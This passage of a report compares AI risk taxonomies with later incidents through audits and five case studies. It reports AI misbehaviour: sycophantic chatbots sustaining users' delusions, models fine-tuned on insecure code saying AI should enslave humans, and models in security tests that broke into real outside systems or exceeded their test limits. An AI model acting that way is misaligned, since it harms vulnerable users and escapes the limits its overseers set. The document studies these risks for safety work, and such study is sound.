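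| Audit | List | Incidents | What did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huwyler | Nine domains | 133 | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | OWASP's ten agent risks | 487 | 36, all out of scope |
| Li and colleagues | Merged list of harms | 499 | One new harm among 41 |

A fourth audit, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), compared proportions. Malicious use made up 22% of 869 incidents, but only 17% of the 967 risks then in MIT's repository and 4% of the risks developers described in their model documentation. By the definition used here, the researchers don't have a blind spot, since 17% of 967 is about 160 entries, though Rao and colleagues call the difference one. The problem with the developers' entries is that they are vague. One warns that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which would cover a deepfake scam under lenient matching, but nobody could work out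 from it what to prevent.

The way researchers sort incidents can also hide a missing category. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes using a language model to assign the incidents in the AI Incident Database to MIT's categories, but mentions no option for an incident that fits none of them. If the model always had to choose a category, its results could not reveal a gap. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) describes a simple alternative, in which a model labelled 100 mentions of AI risk in companies' annual reports without seeing any fixed categories. People merged the resulting 107 labels into eight themes, all of which were already on the study's own list of ten. Nobody seems to have tried this method on a large set of incidents.

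All these audits either compare a list with incidents its compilers could have known about or let the coder interpret the list after the event. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. In 45% of them, the company's filings had mentioned that kind of risk before the incident.

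The filings are for investors, so they are not an attempt to list every harm. When changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80% in November 2024, the filings of Google's parent company had not mentioned that kind of harm, and the next one didn't either. But the study does show how much the matching rule matters. This is the share of incidents whose kind of risk the company disclosed neither before nor after:

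| What counts as a match | Share missed |
|---|---|
| The same one of MIT's 24 subdomains | 50% |
| The same one of MIT's seven domains | 42% |
| Any harm from AI | 26% |

The matching is fairly lenient even in the first row. Almost half of the valid matches that Allmendinger and colleagues checked relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and they expect that matching the wording more closely would raise the share missed.

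None of these audits measures how often a taxonomy had described an incident's mechanism before the incident happened. The five cases below can't establish that rate either, but they allow a closer look at the dates. The scoring uses the descriptions of MIT's 24 subdomains as they stood in March 2026, and earlier taxonomies where they show when a category first appeared.

### Delusions and long chatbot conversations

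On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, planning to kill the Queen. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, and his chatbot companion had told him it was impressed. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that the chatbot sustained and embellished his delusion rather than giving it to him.

The first clear warning seems to be an August 2023 editorial by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. Østergaard had tried ChatGPT and, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. *Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) acknowledges that the warning was speculation at the time. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) describes how reports of real cases then made it look prescient.

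By early 2026 a support group, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The paper uses a mathematical model to show that a chatbot that tends to agree with its user could lead even a perfectly rational person into a false belief. The model makes this mechanism plausible but can't establish how common it is. Clinical evidence is still thin. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that it consists largely of media stories and individual case reports, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual. Østergaard is personally "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but wants researchers to test it.

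Under lenient matching, the taxonomies covered this threat from the start. DeepMind's first taxonomy, published the same month as Chail's break-in, included the risk that people might treat a chatbot as human and rely on it too much. Slattery and colleagues describe MIT's version of the category as including emotional dependence and "inappropriate relationships with or expectations of AI systems". But none of the 24 descriptions mentions delusions or a chatbot that confirms whatever its user believes, so the taxonomies missed the threat under strict matching. Individual entries in MIT's database may be more specific.

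By a strict standard, Østergaard's 2023 warning might also count as only partly correct, because it identified the harm and the people at risk but probably not the main cause. At the time, he suspected that delusions would come from the strangeness of talking to something that seems like a person but isn't one. By 2025 he thought the likely cause was sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree.

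A specialist had named the threat, but the warning did not reach the lists. MIT's literature search would have rejected it both because it was an editorial and because it covered a single kind of risk. The most promising remedy is to have specialists from outside AI try the product and write down what worries them, which is how Østergaard came to think of this threat. The experiment in which senior specialists found gaps in a language model's list also supports this remedy. Neither case shows how many of such specialists' worries turn out to be wrong.

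In a 2025 article, Østergaard suggests that chatbots could also worsen mania by reinforcing an elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, encouraging sexual risk-taking and keeping people awake. This prediction is specific enough that an auditor could check it by strict matching in a few years.

### Broad misalignment after a narrow task

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had further trained the language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as intended, but it also began to give disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to questions unrelated to programming. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate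 reason, such as a computer security class.

Before publication, the researchers mixed their real experimental results into a long list of possible ones and asked colleagues how surprising each would be. The colleagues rated the real results as highly surprising. The survey did not ask anyone to predict what would happen, so it can't show that nobody would have thought of these results. But people who found them surprising when shown them are unlikely to have thought of them unprompted.

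The lenient verdict depends on which taxonomy an auditor picks. DeepMind's taxonomies had no separate category for AI that acts against human goals or values, but MIT's first version in 2024 did. The strict verdict is a miss, because MIT's description of the category doesn't mention that harmless-looking training on one task can change a model's conduct everywhere else. It describes two ways developers might cause such behaviour by accident, and in both the model learns the wrong goal from its training.

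Of the five cases, this one comes closest to a true omission, a threat that nobody had thought of. It is also the mildest so far, because the behaviour appeared in a laboratory. Kumar and colleagues distinguish harm that has happened from harm that researchers have only demonstrated, and by their rule this would be a demonstration.

An expert panel would probably not have helped. The survey suggests that if one member had proposed the threat, the others might have scored it as implausible and cut it. HAZOP's guideword "as well as", which refers to effects beyond the intended result, could have led a team to ask what else a model might learn from bad code. But that is easy to see in hindsight, and there is no evidence that a team would have asked. Testing every retrained model on subjects unrelated to its training would have revealed the effect without anyone having to imagine it. The discovery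 supports this, since the researchers found the wider change by accident.

### Gradual disempowerment, a threat without an event

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to seize it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which is partly why they take account of what people want. If AI takes over most of this work, institutions will have less need to serve people. These losses of influence could also reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence laws.

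Part of the idea dates from 2019, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a society that slowly loses control as machines get better at pursuing easily measured goals. The 2025 paper worked out the mechanism in more detail and applied it to the economy, culture and government.

MIT's subdomain "loss of human agency and autonomy" covers gradual disempowerment under lenient matching, but whether it does under strict matching is harder to decide. The description mentions people delegating key decisions to AI and "feeling disempowered", which is part of the gradual disempowerment argument, but it covers effects on individuals, not institutions that stop needing them. Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control under malfunctions and human autonomy under systemic risks, and gradual disempowerment lies somewhere between the two.

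Gradual disempowerment can't yet be called a success or a failure, because nothing has happened that would settle whether the threat is real. Incident databases are unlikely to settle it later. Li and colleagues point out that these databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over years seldom appear in them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. An auditor who checked taxonomies for omissions using these records would never penalise one for leaving out gradual disempowerment.

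No scanning method has been shown to find such threats reliably. Futures wheels lead people from one consequence to the next, but the longest chains tend to produce vague entries. It may be more useful to choose a measure now, such as the share of government revenue that comes from taxing people's work, and track it every year.

### Security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it.

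OpenAI had reported a near miss two years earlier, in September 2024. One of its models, given a broken security exercise, had used a part of the testing system that was left open by mistake. The model stayed inside the testing system and did no harm, but the report already described a configuration error in a security test and a model that exceeded the intended limits to complete its task.

Under lenient matching, almost any taxonomy with a category for misaligned AI covered the 2026 incidents in advance. Coders might still disagree on the category, with one choosing AI acting against human goals, another cyberattacks, and a third lack of robustness, since the models had misjudged where they were. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) makes the general point that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Under strict matching, the incidents were a miss because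 none of MIT's 24 descriptions mentions a model that mistakes a real system for part of a test.

Few of the risks listed in taxonomies arise before an AI system is released. In MIT's database, 13% do, compared with 62% that arise after release. Slattery and colleagues warn that focusing too much on risks after release could hide threats from development itself.

Testers had foreseen the danger, though. They use simulated surroundings because they expect a model with hacking skills to be dangerous outside them. That safeguard failed, and they seem to have overlooked the combination of an open connection and a model that treats everything around it as simulated, although each part was familiar, as with the cables at Browns Ferry.

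A structured what-if analysis of the test set-up could have raised this with a question such as "What if the network is not closed?" Some indirect support comes from the chemical industry, where consultants blame many missed accidents on leaving out non-routine work. The evidence for reading other people's near misses is better. The German radiotherapy department found many gaps in its list by reading staff reports. An AI company that used the 2024 report in the same way would have had a reason to check its own connections, though nobody can say whether it would have found the error.

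### A correct warning and a false alarm from 2018

The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people, and that a program might eventually pass for someone else in a video call.

In March 2019, the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a caller who sounded like his boss at the German parent company told him to. The company's insurer told the *Wall Street Journal* that the caller had used AI to imitate the voice. Five years later, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the finance chief, were deepfakes. Li and colleagues found several such frauds among their 499 incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation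 rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

This is a success even under strict matching, because the 2018 report identified the method, the medium and the deception. MIT's taxonomy also meets that standard, since its fraud category includes "impersonating a trusted or fake individual for illegitimate financial benefit", although by 2024 that described something already happening.

This threat was perhaps easy to foresee. Criminals had been impersonating company bosses by email for years, and start-ups were already demonstrating cloned voices in 2017. The workshop behind the report brought together people who knew about crime, security and AI, which may have helped them connect the two. But one correct prediction can't show that the workshop made the difference. The warning also didn't prevent the fraud, so this case belongs with the threats that people listed but did too little about.

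The same report describes a scenario in which an assassin slips a robot carrying a bomb in among a ministry's cleaning robots. The robot sweeps with the others until it recognises the finance minister's face, then approaches and explodes. The report covered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. More than eight years later, there is no public record of such an attack.

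An auditor who credits the report for the voice fraud also has to count the robot scenario, though it would be harsh to call it a failed prediction, since it was an illustration without a stated probability. Under strict matching, the scenario is a false alarm so far. Lenient matching could count it as correct, because armies now use drones that can home in on a target by themselves, and these would fit an entry for "attacks with autonomous machines". Lenient matching therefore makes a forecast look more accurate than it was, because it hides omissions and can count false alarms as correct.

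### How the verdicts change

| Threat | First clear description | First observed event | First broad category (lenient) | Mechanism in MIT's 2026 descriptions (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions in chatbot users | August 2023 | December 2021 | 2021, DeepMind | No |
| Broad misalignment after narrow training | February 2025 | February 2025, in a laboratory | 2024, MIT | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2019, in more detail in 2025 | None | 2024, MIT | Partly |
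| Tests that reached real systems | September 2024, as a near miss | 2026 | 2024, MIT | No |
| Impersonation of company bosses | February 2018 | March 2019 | 2018, *Malicious Use* | Yes |
| Robot assassin (false alarm) | February 2018 | None | 2018, *Malicious Use* | No |

Four of the threats have either occurred or been demonstrated in a laboratory. Under lenient matching, a taxonomy had a suitable category before each of the four appeared, but under strict matching this is true only of the impersonation of company bosses.

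These five cases can't be used to estimate an omission rate because of how they were selected. Three were included because they surprised people, one because it shows a success, and one because it has not happened. Five well-known deepfake scams would have given a strict score of five out of five, while five obscure malfunctions might have given zero. The single false alarm can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate either, because nobody has counted how many of the scenarios in the 2018 report came true.

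To calculate a rate, researchers would have to fix a version of the taxonomy before the incidents occur. They could, for example, take MIT's descriptions from March 2026 and draw 200 incidents at random from those that begin in 2027. Two people would separately match each incident to the descriptions under both rules, and could answer "fits nothing". The result would still leave out slow harms and anything that never reached the news, but the incidents would no longer be picked to make a point.
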